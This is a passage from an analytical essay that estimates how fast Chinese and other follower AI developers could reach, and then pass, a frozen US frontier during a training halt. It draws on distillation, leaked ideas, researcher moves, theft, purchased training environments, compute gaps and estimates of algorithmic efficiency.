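The followers' progress should slow once the defences take effect, and the size of the slowdown could in principle show how much they gain from distillation. In November, Tom's Hardware reported estimates that the Chinese lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. But over the same period the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, reportedly postponed releases because it was short of chips. Nobody can yet separate the effect of the defences from that of the chip restrictions. Kimi K3.1 Pro did unusually well for an open model, but Moonshot had probably gathered most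 of the model's training data before the new defences were in place.

### What a frozen teacher can still supply

Most proposals for a halt, including the Sanders-Casar bill, would leave existing frontier models available. Followers could keep training on their outputs until they had copied most of what those models can do.

A halt would even give followers an advantage they lack today. Transcripts now go out of date whenever a leader releases a better model, which is presumably why MiniMax switched to the new Claude within a day. During a halt, a transcript from the best available model would remain as good as any a follower could get. Even if the defences slowed a distiller to a hundredth of its former rate, it could keep collecting useful transcripts for as long as the halt lasted.

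The teacher's help runs out as the student nears the frozen level, because the teacher has fewer and fewer solutions that the student couldn't have found itself, and no stronger teacher replaces it. Hindustan Times compares China's developers to a water-skier, who may sometimes move faster than the boat but depends on it to keep going. mtslive's *America First* concludes that if Chinese progress follows American progress, the United States could slow AI down worldwide without a treaty. The article calls this speculation and notes that no good measure exists of how much of a non-American model's ability comes from American ones.

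IFP's estimate gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If it is correct and the followers' computing power keeps growing as it did before the halt, they would reach each level 13 months after the leaders without learning from frontier models, instead of 6.5 months. So if the leaders withdrew all their models on the first day of the halt, the followers would need at most 13 months to reach the level where the leaders stopped.

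The followers might need much less time, depending on whether they can build on what they have already copied. In the worst case for them, the copied skills don't help them discover anything new, so their models stop improving until their own research would have reached the same level without copying. In the best case, they keep improving from their current level as fast as they did when they could learn from frontier models.

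| What happens to the leaders' models | Months until followers reach the frozen level | Months by which the halt delays a level that the leaders would have reached a year into it |
|---|---|---|
| They stay on sale | 6.5 | 6.5 to 13 |
| The leaders withdraw them at once | 6.5 to 13 | 6.5 to 13 |

Leaving the models on sale therefore adds no custody time. Withdrawing them might add up to 6.5 months, but it would deprive every legitimate customer of access. For capabilities above the frozen level, either version of the halt adds between 6.5 and 13 months.

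Losing the ability to learn from frontier models sets followers back by a fixed number of months, at most 6.5 on these assumptions. After that, their pace depends on their own computing power and research, so a lasting slowdown would need some other cause. IFP's estimate is therefore not evidence that followers would move at half speed for the rest of a halt.

Followers would also keep the transcripts they already have if frontier models were withdrawn. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. Alibaba's archive should therefore be enough to bring future student models most of the way to the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models it was collected from, in the skills it covers. It can't bring them to the level of Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and unlike a live teacher model, it can't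 grade a student model's new attempts.

Followers may never have learned from the best model that exists when a halt begins. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If a halt froze the frontier at such a model, followers would have to learn from models weaker than the one they were trying to match. But selling a closely related model removes much of this protection. Fable 5, which is nearly as capable as Mythos Preview, is on general sale, and one of the distillation campaigns in the September report used a model of the Fable or Mythos class. It was presumably Fable, since Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos.

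A student model can also outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well from versions of Opus. A follower could combine the strengths of several frozen teachers, then improve the result by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests. A frozen model could also grade answers in fields where grading is easier than answering. These methods would let followers move somewhat beyond the frozen level, but Anthropic had full access to Opus, while a follower copying a closed model sees only its text output.

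Followers would have that full access to one another's models. Anyone with a model's weights can see the probability it gives to every possible next token, so the original form of distillation works, and no company can cut off access. This already happens across borders. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes how a Western developer legally used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi in building its own model, Inkling, whereas the terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way. During a halt, such exchanges would spread each follower's discoveries to the rest within months. They would help the strongest follower least, because it could learn from the others only in skills where one of them was ahead.

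## Would ideas, researchers and training data still reach the followers?

Followers also learn from the leaders without using their models. They read papers, reconstruct methods from hints, hire people, steal secrets and buy training material first made for the leaders. According to ChinaTalk, ideas also spread through San Francisco house parties. A halt wouldn't by itself stop any of this, but followers would eventually have less to learn from the leaders.

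### How fast followers have copied breakthroughs

AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a small team of academics nearly reproduced it within seven months, although they knew only the outline of its design. They published their system, RoseTTAFold, on 15 July 2021, the day DeepMind revealed the details of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Ho roughly estimates that it took about half as much computing power to train.

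Companies imitated OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, even sooner. Several released their own within months, including DeepSeek, whose R1 came out about four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of its figure for o1, though Ho calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. He has heard that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

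Much of the help followers get from frontier laboratories is knowing that something can be done. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory succeeds, the others realise that they can too, and put their effort into it. During a halt, followers would have that assurance only for capabilities the frontier had reached before it stopped.

Neither copy fully matched the original. RoseTTAFold scored about ten points below AlphaFold 2, and even the updated R1 trailed o1 on the private WeirdML tasks. People also remember successful imitations and seldom write up failed ones, so copying may usually take longer than seven months.

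The leaders have become more secretive since then. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that they publish fewer papers about their improvements, but that news of improvements leaks quickly and other researchers have replicated breakthroughs from very little information.

### Copying from leaders who have stopped

Ho doubts that copied ideas can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power. His argument has three parts.

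- A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would gain further ground in that time.
- Hearing about a method doesn't show a follower how to make it work. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.
- Ideas and people travel in both directions. The leaders read the followers' papers and hire their researchers, so copying helps both sides.

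This seems right to me while the race continues, but much of the argument depends on the leaders continuing to improve, which a halt would prevent. At 15 index points a year, they gain almost 4 points during a follower's three-month training run. If they have stopped, the follower still spends the three months but doesn't fall 4 points further behind. The leaders could keep collecting the followers' ideas, but couldn't use them to build anything above the frozen level until the halt ended.

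Followers still have to pay for experiments, and that cost matters more once they pass the frozen level. Ho points out that copying mainly helps a company catch up, and that to have a chance of overtaking the leaders it must find new methods faster than they do. Followers have found some new methods, such as GRPO, DeepSeek's cheaper form of reinforcement learning. But modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had far more computing power to experiment with.

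*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives another reason to treat a frozen frontier differently from a moving one. It uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effect of training compute from that of better methods. Compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Methods mattered much more for reaching a fixed score with a smaller model, and a halt turns the frontier into a fixed score. Among the major developers, techniques shared across the field and techniques particular to one company contributed about equally to these efficiency gains.

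So a good deal of useful know-how spread, but far from all of it. The equal split may not hold for today's best models, because the analysis used a low fixed score that a model had already passed by January 2023.

### The ideas that followers haven't copied yet

When a halt began, the leaders would know many things that the followers didn't. Followers would keep benefiting from these ideas for a while as they copied them, but the halt would cut the supply of new ones.

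Suppose that a follower gained 15 points a year before the halt, half of it from its own research and half from copied ideas. Suppose also that the leaders have no new ideas during the halt, and that the uncopied stock shrinks by half every h years as followers absorb it. After t years the follower has gained

7.5t + S(1 − 2^(−t/h)) points

where S is what the whole stock is worth. Copying has to start at its old rate of 7.5 points a year, so S is 7.5h/ln 2, or 5.4 points if h is half a year. The table applies this to a permanent halt with the same 8-point gap as before, and a frontier that would otherwise have advanced by 15 points a year.

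| Time for followers to absorb half of the uncopied ideas | Months until followers reach the frozen level | Months by which the halt delays a level 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left to copy on the first day | 12.8 | 24.8 |
| 3 months | 9.0 | 20.5 |
| 6 months | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| 12 months | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| Copying never runs out | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Nobody knows what share of the followers' progress comes from copied ideas, and the one-half used here is a made-up figure. But the pattern doesn't depend much on that number. The stock of ideas that haven't leaked yet carries followers most of the way to the frozen level at close to their old pace, so the slowdown mainly delays their progress beyond it. Slower leaks shorten the delay, because followers could only have gained 7.5 points a year from slowly leaking ideas if the leaders had a large backlog.

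*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although it puts the American lead at only four to eight months. The group argues that a halt would slow China because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The one-year figure is a judgement, and it accounts for the loss of both new models to distill and new ideas.

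The flow might not stop completely either. Researchers at the leading companies would still read, think and talk, and they could still test ideas on small models if the halt banned only large training runs. A halt that also took away their computing power for experiments would cut the flow much further. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, assumes better methods are available to everyone. It acknowledges that the followers' progress could slow substantially if the leading companies' innovations didn't spread, but argues that followers still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared across the field.

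### Where the researchers would go

A halt would leave many researchers without their main job. Some could move to safety research and others to products, since the companies would still sell their existing models. Others might join a developer that the halt didn't bind. If the halt were voluntary, that developer could be another American company, which researchers could join without moving abroad.

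No frontier company has stopped long enough to show what its researchers would do. The evidence on researchers' moves comes from years when the leading companies were hiring as fast as they could. Even then, more than 30 senior researchers left the United States for China in the year to April 2026, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to recruiters' figures in InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026).

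Thirty people is a small number, but some of them took charge of model development at Chinese companies. VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì để nhân tài AI* describes two cases. Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on its Gemini models, joined ByteDance in February 2025 and took over Seed, the division that builds its main models. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, joined Tencent in December 2025 and by July 2026 was in charge of all Tencent's foundation models.

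Such people then carry what they know between Chinese companies. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed in about a year, and roughly 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

Junior AI researchers still earn more in the United States than in China. Ho estimates that they make around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the American salaries are about twice as high after adjusting for prices. For top researchers, the gap may have disappeared. ChinaTechNews reports packages of up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), and InfoCom claims that the best-paid researchers in China are now better off than those in Silicon Valley after tax and living costs.

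Many more people could move than have done so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites research that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. By 2025, 40.6% of top researchers worked in China, up from 27.1% three years earlier, and 34.2% worked in the United States, down from 46.4%, according to a Carnegie China study reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. More Chinese researchers chose to stay in China, so the shift is not mainly due to frontier staff leaving.

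A halt would give some researchers a reason besides salary to leave, because they could no longer build the world's most capable model at a company bound by the halt. But many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would presumably rather work on safety than help an unbound competitor.

The law does little to stop researchers from taking their know-how elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* explains that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific information, but not the general skill and judgement that people carry from one employer to the next. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. US immigration policy also encourages some researchers to go abroad. InfoCom lists the difficulty of getting permanent residence among the reasons Chinese researchers leave.

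The value of one researcher's knowledge to a new employer is harder to establish. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that AI specialists who change firms bring larger productivity gains when they come from firms with flat hierarchies and a habit of experimenting. But it measures outcomes such as productivity and patents, so it can't be used to estimate how many months a former DeepMind vice-president saves ByteDance. That saving would shrink more slowly during a halt, because a researcher's inside knowledge normally goes out of date quickly, but someone who resigned a year into a halt would still know how to build the best model in existence.

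### Theft

If a follower stole the weights of the best frozen model, it would reach the frozen level that day. It could then publish the weights, which would immediately end the leaders' control over that capability. A weaker model, Meta's LLaMA, leaked from its controlled release in March 2023, and outsiders soon built a family of models on it.

AI Futures Project considers US companies far from secure against a determined government. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that protecting unpublished methods is probably even more neglected than protecting weights. Methods are also harder to guard, because weights are enormous files, while it may be possible to explain the key to a better training method in a conversation.

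Training data can be stolen too. On 30 March 2026 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes from the data company Mercor. Kannegieter reports in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the data was allegedly for sale for $1 million, less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days. It was unclear, however, how much of the four terabytes was valuable training data and how much was personal information about Mercor's experts.

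A halt would give thieves a fixed target, but it would also give companies time to protect it. AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rapidly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability, because if it races ahead now, China might steal each new model soon after it is built.

### Training material at second hand

Followers can buy much of what they want. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with marking criteria written by professional designers or consultants. It found at least nine American companies that sell data or environments to Chinese developers.

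Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around this industry, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. They also cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power to train on each task, so a bad one can waste more money on computing than it cost to buy. Knowing what the leaders bought helps a developer avoid bad tasks, and Chinese developers reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic for that reason.

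The leaders can pay for exclusivity, at four to five times the normal price, but it doesn't always last. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* relays a story heard repeatedly off the record. In it, a leading developer pays about $10 million for a dataset that the vendor may not resell for one or two months, and then companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. Even when exclusivity holds, ChinaTalk notes, the vendor has learned which mistakes to avoid when it builds something similar for the next customer.

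The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to industry estimates that Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* repeats from the American edition. That figure covers all kinds of data work, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) says nobody has given a separate figure for environments. Lambert, quoted by bayesiansapien (2026), found that Chinese researchers also spend meaningful time building environments themselves because the data they can buy is often poor.

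In the first months of a halt, training environments that the leaders had already used would suit followers well. A model learns only from tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time. A task that has become too easy for the leaders' models may therefore be at the right difficulty for a model several months behind. Once followers approach the level at which the leaders stopped, the old tasks become too easy for them too, and somebody has to design harder ones without knowing which will work.

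Vendors would have good reason to sell to followers, because a halt would remove much of the demand from their biggest customers. AfterQuery, an American vendor, reportedly already earns half of its revenue from Chinese customers. Washington could stop these sales more easily than it could stop people from talking, and Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that existing US law is enough to do so. Followers would still have the environments they already own, which developers can reuse for later models.

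### Safety research as a new source of ideas

Many supporters of a halt want the leaders to use it for safety research and publish the results. Some of those results would help followers build more capable models. For instance, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to make chatbots helpful, grew partly out of safety research.

AI Futures Project proposes that US companies devote a fixed share of their computing power, such as 25%, to safety research during a slowdown. The companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code, with exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. The group expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, and thinks regulators would struggle to tell the two apart. Publication would avoid this problem, because if a company used its safety budget to advance capabilities, all its competitors could use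 the research too.

Those competitors would include the followers. AI Futures Project assumes in its modelling that the safety work advances capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the companies' computing power on capabilities would. Because US companies have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, 5% of the US companies' computing power equals 80% of the Chinese companies' total. The 5% is an assumption, and followers couldn't use all of the resulting progress, but even a fraction would substantially help developers who were losing their other sources of ideas.

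The group is therefore more cautious about openness when only one country slows down, and recommends publishing all AI research only under an international agreement. In a national halt, companies could publish selectively, for example by releasing their tests for dangerous behaviour but withholding methods that make training more reliable. The released tests could still help followers train models, since developers can turn a good test into a training environment. But if companies kept everything secret, followers would approach the frozen level without the leaders' safety methods.

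## Do the followers have the computing power to catch up and go further?

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI spent even more. Followers can copy a method cheaply, but they still need chips to train a model with it. During a halt, they would have to reach the level where the frontier stopped with whatever compute they had or could get.

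MiniMax and Zhipu are much smaller than Alibaba and ByteDance, so their budgets overstate the richest followers' disadvantage. But the gap in computing power between the United States and China is about as wide, at 16 to one according to IFP. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage at tenfold and growing, and equated that with one to two years of progress.

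AI companies use compute for final training runs, experiments and answering customers' requests. Most of the spending goes on experiments, because a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers therefore repeat their most promising experiments at larger sizes before a full training run.

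*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts this into a formula:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / compute for one frontier training run

Here x is how many times less compute an experiment needs when small runs are used to predict large results. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are reliable, x is 1,000. A company with enough research compute for three full-size runs could then do 3,000 experiments. If its next model needed ten times as much compute and its research compute stayed the same, it could do only 300. More efficient algorithms don't change the ratio of research compute to training compute, since they make both more effective by the same factor.

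### How fast the compute requirement falls

Followers can reach a given capability with less compute than the leaders used, because researchers improve algorithms and training data every year. If the compute required falls to a third each year, a model that took 900 units to train would take 300 a year later and 100 the year after that. Researchers usually call this trend "algorithmic progress", though much of it may come from better data.

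The best-known estimate, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, is about threefold a year. The study fitted a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, so it left out the gains from reasoning models. It also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Ho has since acknowledged that this was false, and that a critic's correction could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower.

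In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year, using the method behind the ECI. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of a family share a training recipe. This gave an average k of 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute requirement therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

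The estimate of k is very uncertain because it is based on only twelve Llama models. The first two families imply fivefold and fourfold falls per year, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold fall. The full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, because the student's total doesn't include the compute used for the teacher.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, measures something closer to what followers do. For a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it finds the first model to reach that score and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. A line fitted through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed. The median fall across scores is 16-fold, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement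 is 57-fold, which the title rounds up. The paper includes distilled models, on the grounds that developers will use existing models to train new ones.

Some of these lines rest on very few models. At one score, the line implies that the compute needed fell 30,000-fold in a year. Grok 3 reached that score first, with an enormous training run, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. That difference reflects the two companies' methods rather than a week of progress. Comparing two Qwen models gives a more believable result. The newer one came out 7.5 months after the older, took about a tenth of the compute and scored higher.

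Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, one of Ho's co-authors on the sixfold estimate, criticised the analysis in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He first attributed the high numbers to two unusually inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but withdrew this when a rerun without them still gave 16-fold and 44-fold. He still thinks the numbers are too high, because newer models are tuned more heavily to benchmarks and use more compute on each answer, but he agrees that threefold is too low. He forecast that the compute needed to reach one capability level would fall about 13-fold over the following year. MIRI's analyst forecast 20-fold, so their forecasts are closer together than the headline estimates.

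Epoch AI's more recent best guess is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate covers all training compute, including what developers use after pretraining.

### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a follower can give its largest training run a tenth of the compute that went into the frozen model. It can match the model once the requirement has fallen tenfold. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year and the follower's own compute grows by a factor of g, this takes

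12 × log(10) / (log(r) + log(g)) months

If the follower's compute stays constant, g is 1. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, so the table uses g = 4.1 as a fast case.

| Yearly fall in the compute requirement | Months to match the frozen model, constant compute | Compute doubles each year | Compute grows 4.1-fold a year |
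|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho's 2024 study) | 25 | 15 | 11 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's guess) | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 7 | 6 | 5 |

More chips help most when efficiency improves slowly. A follower that grows its compute at the fast rate saves 14 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, but less than two months if efficiency improves 60-fold a year.

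The present lag gives a rough check on these rates. Suppose followers' training runs have been a tenth the size of the leaders', and both have grown 4.1-fold a year. A lag of 6.4 months, equivalent to an 8-point gap on the ECI, then implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 18-fold a year, which is close to MIRI's median. But on private benchmarks open models lag by eight to ten months, which implies a fall of only four- to eightfold a year. So the higher estimates of catch-up progress may partly reflect how well followers do on public tests.

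The catch-up rate is the right one to use until followers reach the frozen level, because it includes their gains from distillation and imitation, which would both still be possible early in a halt. But it is based on years when the leaders were still improving their methods and training runs were growing.

### Would efficiency keep improving?

If the leaders stopped experimenting, followers would lose part of the research behind these rates. Suppose half of the progress comes from the leaders, so that a 16-fold fall combines a fourfold fall from their work with a fourfold fall from the followers' work. Without the leaders, the fall would be only fourfold, and every time in the constant-compute column would double. Ideas from the leaders that hadn't yet spread would reduce the loss for the first few months.

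A halt might not stop the experiments, however, since most research on efficiency uses far less compute than the Sanders-Casar bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind each original paper. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though some of these needed a lot of hardware to test.

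Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls probably won't slow it in rival countries. But he counted only published experiments, so his totals leave out failed attempts, later full-scale tests and the secret methods of closed companies. The compute used for innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take 10²⁴ operations in 2028, which is a tenth of the bill's threshold but a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1.

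Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect a bigger slowdown. They trained small models with and without various innovations and found that most saved less than half of the compute. The large savings came from changes that work better the more compute a developer has. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute in their smallest comparison and a twenty-ninth in a larger one. They extrapolate that two such changes account for 88% of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale.

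On this account, efficiency seemed to improve every year largely because developers kept enlarging their training runs, which let them gain more from a few old discoveries. A follower whose compute stopped growing would miss much of that improvement. The constant-compute column would then overstate the follower's prospects, and limits on its chips would hold back both its compute and its efficiency.

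The Transformer shows how this can be true even though many discoveries take little compute. Barnett estimates that its inventors used only 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips. A developer with little compute could have found it, but would have seen only a fraction of its value. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by University of Chicago researchers and published by Epoch AI, likewise found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

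Neither study establishes how much a tenfold handicap would set back a developer such as DeepSeek, which already trains at a scale where the Transformer's advantage is very large. Gundlach and colleagues experimented with tiny models and extrapolated their results by several orders of magnitude. They also didn't test improvements in data. Epoch AI notes that capabilities kept rising in the year before its article even though training compute hardly grew, and considers better data the more likely explanation. Followers could still improve their data during a halt, so efficiency would probably keep rising, but more slowly than before.

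### Where the leaders' compute could go

A halt on training would free many chips, and the easiest use for them would be to serve existing models. Companies could take on more customers, lower their prices or let each model work longer on a problem. Working longer can improve a model's results, as AISI's and Lyptus Research's tests of hacking showed, so the best available performance could keep rising for a while without anyone training a stronger model. Lower prices would also make it cheaper for followers to collect answers for distillation.

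Safety research could use more of the chips, but the 25% share that AI Futures Project proposes would still leave most of them for something else. The owners could also leave chips idle, but they would lose money on them while newer chips made them less valuable. They wouldn't have to leave any idle unless the terms of the halt required it.

Of the possible uses for the chips, leasing or selling them to followers would shorten a halt most. With a 16-fold American advantage, a sixteenth of America's compute would double China's. Doubling a follower's training compute on the first day of a halt would bring it to the frozen level about eight months sooner if the compute required were falling threefold a year, five months sooner at sixfold and three at 16-fold. A halt that left cloud companies looking for new customers could therefore lose much of the time it gained. Renting would be simple for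 followers in countries that US export controls don't cover, and the law has been surprisingly permissive about renting to Chinese followers too.

### Rented, smuggled and home-made chips

US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. As of May 2026, they didn't cover remote use, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for tighter controls. It cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close this loophole, but by May the Senate hadn't passed the bill. By November, the US government had nevertheless made it harder to rent chips this way.

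Smuggling supplies some of the rest. Prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to US officials and media reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model as of May on chips that cannot legally be sold in China. Astral Codex Ten reports IFP's projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling. The ratio would fall to ten with smuggling at its usual rate, and to about two if Washington also allowed large legal sales.

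These projections are more than a year old, and they depend on policy, which a halt could change. Nvidia has lobbied hard to sell to China, and it would have more reason to lobby if a halt stopped its biggest American customers from building training clusters. If the US government then allowed more sales, the followers' compute might grow faster during the halt than before it.

Chinese factories can't replace American chips soon. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and struggles to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that less than half of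 the chips from SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. Developers also complained that Huawei's software was unstable and poorly documented. Most kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run finished models.

But a small share of Nvidia's output is still a lot of compute. Blablová and Rahman calculated that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, which is 2,500 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. In practice, dozens of Chinese developers share the chips, much of the capacity goes to serving customers, and large clusters run inefficiently. A government that wanted to pass the frontier during a halt could concentrate more of these chips in one company. That company might then have much more than the tenth assumed above, even if the country stayed far behind.

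Epoch AI expects the gap between the two countries' compute not to narrow much before about 2028 or 2029, and is less sure after that. The gap would matter less during a halt than it does now, because followers would be trying to match a frozen model. If American companies widened the gap by buying more chips to serve customers, followers would need no more compute to match that model. They would fail to match it only if their own compute grew too slowly.

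### Matching the frozen level and passing it

The budget a follower needs to match the frozen model shrinks every year, and the follower can learn from that model through distillation. Distillation helps much less beyond that level, so going further depends on more compute and better methods.

In Ho and colleagues' figures, frontier models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on their scale, about 0.3 of it from better methods and the rest from more compute. By this rough comparison, a follower whose compute never grew would advance at a little over half the frontier's former speed, as long as methods kept improving. That is 7 to 9 points a year on the ECI, close to the 7.5 points assumed earlier for slower followers.

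With k at 0.168, a year of frontier progress is worth about 26 times as much compute. So a follower that starts with a tenth of the frozen model's compute has to make up a factor of 10 to match that model, and a factor of about 260 to match what the leaders would have had a year later. The next table assumes that the compute requirement keeps falling sixfold a year.

| Follower's compute | Months to match the frozen model | Months to reach the level the leaders would have reached in a year | Months by which the halt delays that level |
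|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 15 | 37 | 25 |
| Doubles each year | 11 | 27 | 15 |
| Grows 4.1-fold a year | 9 | 21 | 9 |

Once the follower passes the frozen level, the delay grows only if the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leaders' did. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing a follower after that point than at keeping it from getting there. The delay past the frozen level is probably longer than the table shows, because the follower also has to run the experiments that the leaders used to run.

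Controls on compute can't keep followers below the frozen level indefinitely while efficiency keeps improving. To do so for five years, governments would have to limit each follower's training runs to 1/243 of the frozen model's compute if the compute needed to match that model fell threefold a year. If it fell sixfold a year, the limit would be about 1/7,800, and at 16-fold, less than a millionth. The leading Chinese developers already have far more compute than the stricter limits would allow, so governments would have to take chips away from them as well as refuse to sell them new ones.

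## Would the followers keep publishing their weights?

If chip controls can't hold the followers below the frozen level, one of them will eventually match it and have to decide whether to publish its weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 12 days after it began selling the model as an online service. Twelve days after that, Alibaba launched a model that it says is better at coding, but did not publish the weights.

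### Why trailing developers give models away

Most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Amazon has published the strongest American one, Ergo, and the French company Mistral also publishes weights. All of these companies trail the closed frontier, so they can't attract users by having the best model and need to offer something else.

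Free downloads have attracted many users to Chinese models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Developers had built more than 151,000 modified models on Alibaba's Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese developers' models handled over 45% of the weekly volume by April 2026. That share exaggerates their popularity because most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI points out.

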